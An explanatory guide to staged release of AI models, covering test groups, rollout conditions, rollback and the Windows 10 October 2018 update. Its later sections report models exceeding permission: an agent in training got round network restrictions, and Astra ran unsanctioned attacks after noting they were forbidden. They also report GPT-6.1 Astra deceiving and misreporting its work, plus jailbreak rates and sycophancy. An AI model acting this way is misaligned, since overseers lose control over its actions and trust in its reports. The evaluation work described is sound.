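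These forecasts also cover only the kinds of work done by the employees whose conversations they replay, and they can go out of date. OpenAI found more reasoning about grading and monitoring in its simulation for Astra than in its earlier one for GPT-5.6, and attributed the increase to a change in the conversations. Even a single company's programmers can change their habits enough within months to affect the results.

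Outsiders can run a weaker version of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose participants got free use of ChatGPT and explicitly agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. An independent evaluator could use WildChat to check a developer's claims about chat, but not about agents.

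### When a random sample is worth the risk

A random sample of a product's current users represents them better than any other group. It is less reliable for children, people who join later and very small groups for whom the developer set no quota. To estimate how often a defect occurs among all users, a developer should trust a well-run random test over any number of testimonials.

Ordinary users also have the least tolerance for harm, because few have knowingly agreed to the risk and some are too vulnerable to cope with it. A developer should therefore give a model to a random sample of them only after the model has passed deployment simulation and expert testing, and the sample should be no larger than the developer needs to answer the question being studied.

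Individual users usually give poor feedback, often just a thumbs up or thumbs down. The developer can learn far more from the whole sample's conversations, as long as it keeps a comparison group and has someone other than the users judge the answers.

Random users are under little commercial pressure, since they aren't hoping for another invitation or planning a launch. The pressure instead affects what the developer chooses to measure. Approval and frequent use are good for revenue, so the developer will be tempted to treat them as signs of quality. It should decide before the test which harms it will count, and it should never let higher approval outweigh an unexplained warning from its own experts.

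## Putting the groups in order and deciding when to widen access

Before choosing an order, a developer should list the defects it fears. Each entry must be specific enough for a tester to recognise, such as "tells someone to stop taking prescribed medicine" rather than "unsafe advice". The developer then uses the calculation of expected reports to assign each defect to at least one group that would probably reveal it. If no group would, the defect stays on the list as untested until the developer recruits people who could find it or accepts the risk.

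The developer orders the groups by how well it can contain the harm they might suffer or cause. A random sample comes near the end because its members have agreed to the least, even though it would give the best estimate of a defect's frequency from the first day. Before the first group starts, the developer sets the conditions for giving each later group access. Whenever it changes the checkpoint, it repeats the tests whose results the change could affect.

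Microsoft releases Windows updates in a similar order, which it describes in *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018). Employees who work on Windows run the latest internal version on their own machines. Volunteers called Insiders and businesses in preview programmes get it next. Microsoft then offers the finished update to a small percentage of "seekers", who ask for it early, and finally to everyone else in phases.

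Microsoft uses a machine-learning model to pick the devices that get an update first, and holds the update back from any device it expects to have trouble. This protects the owners of those devices but makes the early results look better than the later ones will be, so an AI developer should be careful about copying the rule.

### An invented plan

All the numbers in this plan are made up. A developer wants to put a new model into an assistant with 10 million weekly users, who each have ten conversations a week. The assistant answers questions and drafts text, but it can't send messages or change files, so employees can try it with little danger to outsiders. The developer has already run its own tests and a deployment simulation.

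| Weeks | Group | Defects it should reveal | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1,000 employees | Broken features, errors in code and office work | Someone has explained every serious failure in the logs |
| 3–6 | Four evaluator teams | Help with weapons or hacking, weak safeguards, bad advice to people in crisis | All four teams have reported, and have retested every serious failure after its repair |
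| 5–8 | 200 invited testers, half of them novices | Confusing or irritating behaviour | The developer has measured every serious fault that several testers reported independently, and repaired the common ones |
| 5–8 | 20 firms | Worse results in specialised work, blocked legitimate requests | No firm finds an important task clearly worse than before |
| 9 | 0.1% of users | Harms in ordinary use | Reviewers find no severe harm |
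| 10 | 1% of users | Rarer harms, differences between languages | Reviewers find no severe harm |
| 11 | 10% of users | Harms too rare for the smaller samples | Reviewers find no severe harm |

The evaluators start in week 3 so that they don't waste time on faults employees would quickly find. They give preliminary findings by the end of week 4, before any testers or firms get the model. SecureBio needed only five days to produce preliminary findings for GPT-6.2 Astra. The testers and firms can then start during the evaluators' last two weeks, which shortens the schedule by a fortnight.

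Half of the 200 invited testers are beginners, because power users can't show how a beginner will cope. If something about the model confuses 5% of beginners, there is a 99% chance that it confuses at least one of these 100. But small groups are nearly useless for finding rare harms. The testers hold about 8,000 conversations in four weeks, so a harm that occurs once in 50,000 conversations has an 85% chance of not occurring in any of them, even if the testers use the assistant exactly as the public does.

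### What stopping at each stage saves

Suppose the new model causes such a harm, the old model doesn't, and all the groups before the random samples miss it.

| Share of users | Users | Conversations in the week | Expected harms in the week | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 million | 20 | 22 |
| 10% | 1 million | 10 million | 200 | 222 |
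| 100% | 10 million | 100 million | 2,000 | 2,222 |

If the developer restores the old model after the first week, it avoids 220 harms over the next two weeks and 2,000 in every week after that. Stopping after the second week still avoids the 200 harms of the 10% stage. After the third week, 222 harms have already happened, and stopping avoids only the 2,000 a week that would follow full release.

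To stop, however, the developer has to know about the harm. If it relies on users, and each harm has a 1% chance of leading to a report, the chance of hearing about the harm is 2% in the first week and 18% in the second. If one report is enough to make the developer restore the old model at the end of that week, about 400 harms will occur on average before it does. That is much better than the 2,000 that would occur if it gave everyone the model at once, but most of the benefit of going slowly is lost.

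If reviewers check every conversation in the samples and catch half the harms, the average falls to about nine. An automatic reviewer would have to do most of this checking. If it wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms in the first week for each real harm it finds. One person can read these in a few days.

If a developer finds the harm during the 10% week and only postpones full release, the new model will still cause 200 harms a week. To stop them, the developer has to restore the old model for the people who already have the new one, and it should practise doing so beforehand. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, and in this example a day's delay at full release would mean nearly 300 harms.

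Caution can also cause harm when the new model is safer than the old one. Suppose the old model does this harm twice in 50,000 conversations and the new one only once. The old model then causes 4,000 harms a week, and the three weeks of sampling allow about 5,800 harms that the new model would have prevented. A developer can therefore justify shorter stages when it is repairing a known and serious fault, if it has tested the repair and knows what else the repair changed. An improvement in ordinary tasks, such as working with spreadsheets, doesn't justify them.

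### Setting the conditions

A useful condition specifies what the developer will measure, how much evidence it needs and what it will do if the result is bad. In Microsoft's example from Windows, the goal was an average Wi-Fi connection time of 3 seconds, and a recent update averaged 1.5 seconds over 101 million connections. It is easy to tell whether an update has met that goal, but an average is a poor measure of rare failures. If 1,000 machines could no longer connect, the average would hardly change, so conditions about harm should be based on the number of cases.

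If reviewers who miss nothing read 100,000 conversations and find no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. At full release, with 100 million conversations a week, that would mean up to 3,000 harms a week. A clean week with 0.1% of users is therefore a good reason to expand to 1%, but not to everyone. After a clean week at 1%, the upper limit for full release falls to 300 harms a week, and after one at 10% it falls to 30. If the reviewers catch only half of the cases, each limit doubles.

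The developer can also work backwards from the amount of harm it will accept. If it will accept at most 100 cases of some harm a week after release, it needs 3 million conversations without a single case. It can get these from 3% of users in one week or from 1% in three weeks. Both options involve the same number of conversations, but the second leaves more time to notice a problem and stop.

Conditions without numbers are hard to check. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run while it did smaller-scale work to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", in a passage quoted by Constellation Research. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. OpenAI didn't say in advance how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders can't judge whether it waited long enough. A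 condition for releasing a model could have the same weakness.

A stage should never end just because its planned end date has arrived. If the reviewers have read only a tenth of the conversations by then, or a firm hasn't yet run its benchmark, the stage isn't over.

### Three changes to the plan

**Dangerous cyber capability.** The table of harms is based on the assumption that a group a tenth of the size suffers a tenth of the harm. That assumption fails for a model that can break into computer networks, because one malicious user could do most of the damage. If one person in 10,000 would misuse the model, a 0.1% sample has a 63% chance of including at least one. Evaluators should therefore test such a model in sealed systems before most employees get it, and vetted partners should get it next. A random sample should get it only with its dangerous abilities blocked, and only after professional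 attackers have failed to remove the block.

The developer should also tighten security as soon as it suspects the capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter requirements, more than three weeks before it announced that the model had reached that level. It then planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of alpha testers and later to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue.

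On OpenAI's set of tests that try to trick a model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even at Astra's rate, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. Developers therefore also need classifiers and a way to cut off accounts that keep trying.

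**A small change of personality.** Each occurrence does little harm, but there are many. Suppose users ask for personal guidance in a tenth of conversations, and an update makes the model flatter them in 12% of those conversations instead of 9%. At full release, the model would flatter users in 300,000 more conversations a week. The developer can detect the change in the first week, because a 0.1% sample includes about 10,000 requests for guidance and a comparison with the old model needs only about 1,600 per version.

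The developer should still run the 1% stage for at least four weeks, as with any change of personality. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The developer can, however, drop the firms and limit the evaluators' work to a standard set of safety tests.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can't take them back once people have downloaded them. It should therefore carry out the whole plan with the model on its own servers, then offer it there to everyone for perhaps three months before publishing the weights. Testers should also use the model through those servers, because a copy given to them might leak.

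Even if a hosted trial with ordinary users turns up no problems, publishing the weights may be unsafe, because anyone who downloads them can remove the surrounding safeguards and train the model to stop refusing. Evaluators have to try this themselves, and the developer should publish the weights only if it could accept releasing the version they produce.

### When the checkpoint changes

Developers often improve a model while people are testing it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that after early testers criticised GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI believed some of them had missed last-minute improvements. If OpenAI is right, some of the complaints were out of date by launch day, but so were any good results from the same version. A developer that discounts complaints about an old version should also discount the tests that version passed.

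Repeating eleven weeks of work after every change would be impractical, so the developer has to decide what each change could have affected. OpenAI adjusted the refusals of both GPT-6.2 models after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before, according to a system card passage quoted by thezvi. After such a change, a developer should repeat the jailbreak tests and ask the firms whether the model now blocks more of their legitimate work, but it has little reason to ask the novices again whether the menus confuse them.

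The developer should also repeat a short set of tests for every important defect after each change, even one that seems minor, because changes can interact. The GPT-4o update combined several improvements, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early view was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The simplest protection is a date after which nobody may change the model, because no early users will have tried a repair made the night before a launch. In the invented plan, this date could be the end of week 8, just before the random samples begin. If the developer has to repair something during the 1% stage, it should give the repaired model to the 0.1% group for several days before continuing.

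### How reports get lost: the Windows 10 update of October 2018

Microsoft began releasing an update to Windows 10 on 2 October 2018 and paused it two days later after some people's files disappeared. At that point, only people who had clicked "check for updates" could get it. In *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018), Microsoft put the losses at 0.01% of installations. More than 700 million devices ran Windows 10 each month, so at the same rate a full release would have deleted files on about 70,000 of them. This estimate is rough because people who look for updates may set up their computers differently from other users.

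Microsoft introduced the fault while responding to feedback. Windows lets people move standard folders, such as Documents, to another place. After the previous update, in April, some people who had done this complained of an extra, empty copy of the folder. Microsoft wrote code to delete the empty copies. Combined with another change, that code deleted the original folder even when it still contained files.

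Insiders had reported lost files months before the release. Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped past Microsoft*, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that engineers mistook this for a harmless problem they already knew about. For two years, Microsoft had received a few complaints each month that an update had deleted someone's files. Engineers had found that Windows was sometimes logging people into a temporary account, where their documents folder looked empty although the files were safe in their own account. Microsoft added a message to explain this. Insiders whose files really had been deleted described the same symptom.

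Fortune's *Problems with Windows 10 update* (2018) gives a different explanation, that nobody flagged the problem because it seemed to affect only a few users. Both could be true, since a few reports are easier to attribute to a familiar cause. Microsoft's posts explain the fault in detail but not why its staff missed the warnings. MSPoweruser complained in *Microsoft explains why the October 2018 issue should never have happened* that Microsoft had delivered no "real autopsy".

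According to bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims*, Microsoft also released the update without first giving it to the usual final group of Insiders. That group might have produced more reports, but the engineers could have misread those as well.

Microsoft then let Insiders rate the severity of the problems they reported, so that staff could spot a serious problem even if few people reported it. Windows Central describes a scale from one to ten and expects some people to exaggerate. Microsoft gave the repaired update to Insiders first, on 9 October, and resumed the public release on 13 November. *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018) explains that Microsoft found no further data loss among Insiders or on the millions of devices that already had the update, and then widened access more slowly than before.

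The severity rating was a sensible change, but it deals only with reports that staff overlook. According to Windows Central's sources, the engineers saw these reports and misunderstood them. A user logged into the temporary account would also have rated the loss of all their files a ten.

AI developers face the same danger, because their users also describe symptoms and rarely know the cause. If a user writes that the assistant told them to stop taking their tablets, a busy engineer may file this under a known problem with misread dosage tables. A developer should forbid staff to close a report of severe or irreversible harm as a duplicate until someone has examined that case and confirmed the cause. If 30 such reports arrive each week and each takes two hours to examine, fewer than two full-time employees can handle them. No stage should end while one of these reports is open.

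### When the groups disagree

The groups will often give conflicting evidence about a model because they use it differently. The developer should decide beforehand whose evidence counts for each kind of defect.

| Defect | Evidence that should prevail | Evidence that should not outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fail under attack | An evaluator's repeatable attack | A quiet preview with vetted partners |
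| Dangerous capability | The highest credible result | Lower scores from other teams |
| An agent exceeds its permission | A confirmed case in the logs | A clean result in a different test |
| Flattery or emotional dependence | Graders other than the user, later outcomes | Approval ratings |
| Worse work in one profession | A firm's comparison with the old model | A better average on general benchmarks |
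| Confusing to beginners | Novices | Power users |
| How common a defect is | A reviewed random sample | Testers' anecdotes |

In most rows, evidence that a defect exists outweighs somebody else's failure to find it. Every model has defects, though, so not every defect should stop a release. Evaluators or testers can establish that a defect is real, and the random sample, if it is safe to use, can show whether the defect is common enough to matter.

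GPT-6 Astra is an example of such a conflict. It did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test of whether a model attacks a forbidden system, but the UK's AISI found the opposite in a different simulation, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target depends on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes continued after AISI had explicitly told it that anything not listed was out of bounds, and it sometimes reasoned that an action was not permitted and then took it.

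AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation, so the results are not an estimate of how it behaves for customers. But they show that its good behaviour in OpenAI's test did not extend to every similar situation. AISI's evidence should therefore outweigh OpenAI's on whether the model reliably stays within its permission. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

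Disagreements about dangerous capabilities need a slightly different rule, which is that the developer should prepare for the highest result. A team can easily underestimate a model by prompting it badly or because the model doesn't try, but it is harder to get expert work out of a model that can't do it. For example, according to thezvi, when outside teams tested GPT-6.2 Astra's knowledge of biology, Sequitur Research found large improvements over the earlier model, while SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions.

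The exception is a model whose training data included the answers. OpenAI worried about this when Astra got a perfect score on a public test of attacks on known software flaws, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the new test.

### Who may stop a release

At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend approval or ask for more evaluation or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A board committee oversees these decisions. It has had the authority to delay a release since at least September 2024, according to *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*, a copy of a Verge report. These roles may have changed, because Axios' *OpenAI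 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

This arrangement has two weaknesses. The executives who make the final decision are also responsible for revenue. And the committee that could overrule them learns about safety evaluations from briefings by the company's leadership, so it may not hear about a concern that the leadership has already dismissed. A developer can correct this by letting the head of safety and the outside evaluators report directly to the committee, so that outside testers who find a serious failure can tell someone other than the people who want to launch quickly.

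More people should have the power to stop a release than to approve one. An engineer on duty at night should be able to restore the old model without asking anyone. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In the invented plan, a delay that long at full release would lead to about 30 more harms.

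Nervous employees might stop every release, so the developer can limit the delay by making an emergency stop last two days. A named person then has to extend or lift it and give written reasons, so most false alarms delay a release by two days. The person who lifts the stop should not be the one who promised the launch date.

That person will face pressure from several directions. Customers expect access as soon as they hear of a model. When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra first to businesses in its cybersecurity programme, many subscribers to its most expensive personal plan complained, according to the Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Altman apologised, and OpenAI promised paying subscribers compensation for each day they waited, as Infobae's *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento “caótico” de GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports. This was fair to the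 subscribers, but it also made each further day of caution more expensive. A developer can avoid that by announcing a model only when it is ready to widen access, or by announcing the conditions for wider access instead of a date.

Rivals add to the pressure. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). A reasonable argument for this is that withholding a dangerous ability achieves little once anyone can get it elsewhere. But the argument applies only to abilities the rival's model has, and it doesn't justify releasing a model that flatters its users or hides what it has done.

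Investors' expectations are harder to see from outside. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* reported that OpenAI slowed some of its training in August 2026 despite reasons to move fast, including a coming stock-market listing and competition from Anthropic and makers of open-weight models. The person who can stop a release should have no bonus that depends on the launch and should not take part in raising money. Shares in the company are harder to avoid, but the developer can at least forbid that person from selling any around a release.

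### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had decided against it. According to Mint's account of that report, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

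The model was also better at complex work and less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. So OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, even though it would have impressed customers and the company's developer conference was about to begin.

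This is the clearest public case of a large developer stopping a release over a model's behavior rather than its ability to help criminals. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before any public release, and its head of safety systems explained the decision openly.

The timing makes it harder to know how much the case proves. A few days earlier, after the incident of 20 September, OpenAI had suspended most work in which its most capable models used tools. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model involved, but the suspension may have made an October launch difficult. Altman had also joined other executives that month in calling for slower development, so a release followed by another scandal would have been especially embarrassing. Stopping a launch may be harder when a company is under less public scrutiny.

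OpenAI has not published the model's scores or the bar it failed to meet. It also has not said whether employees found the problems in their daily work or only in tests, whether any outsiders had tried the model, or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Jain gave the reasons for the decision, but the public accounts do not include who made it or whether anyone argued for a release.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, although the model left known obstacles out of its reports about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra had. GPT-6.2 Astra may have stayed within its permission much better than GPT-6.1 Astra did, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it would not accept in September. The most important missing information is how GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the same tests. Without those scores, nobody outside the company can tell which happened.
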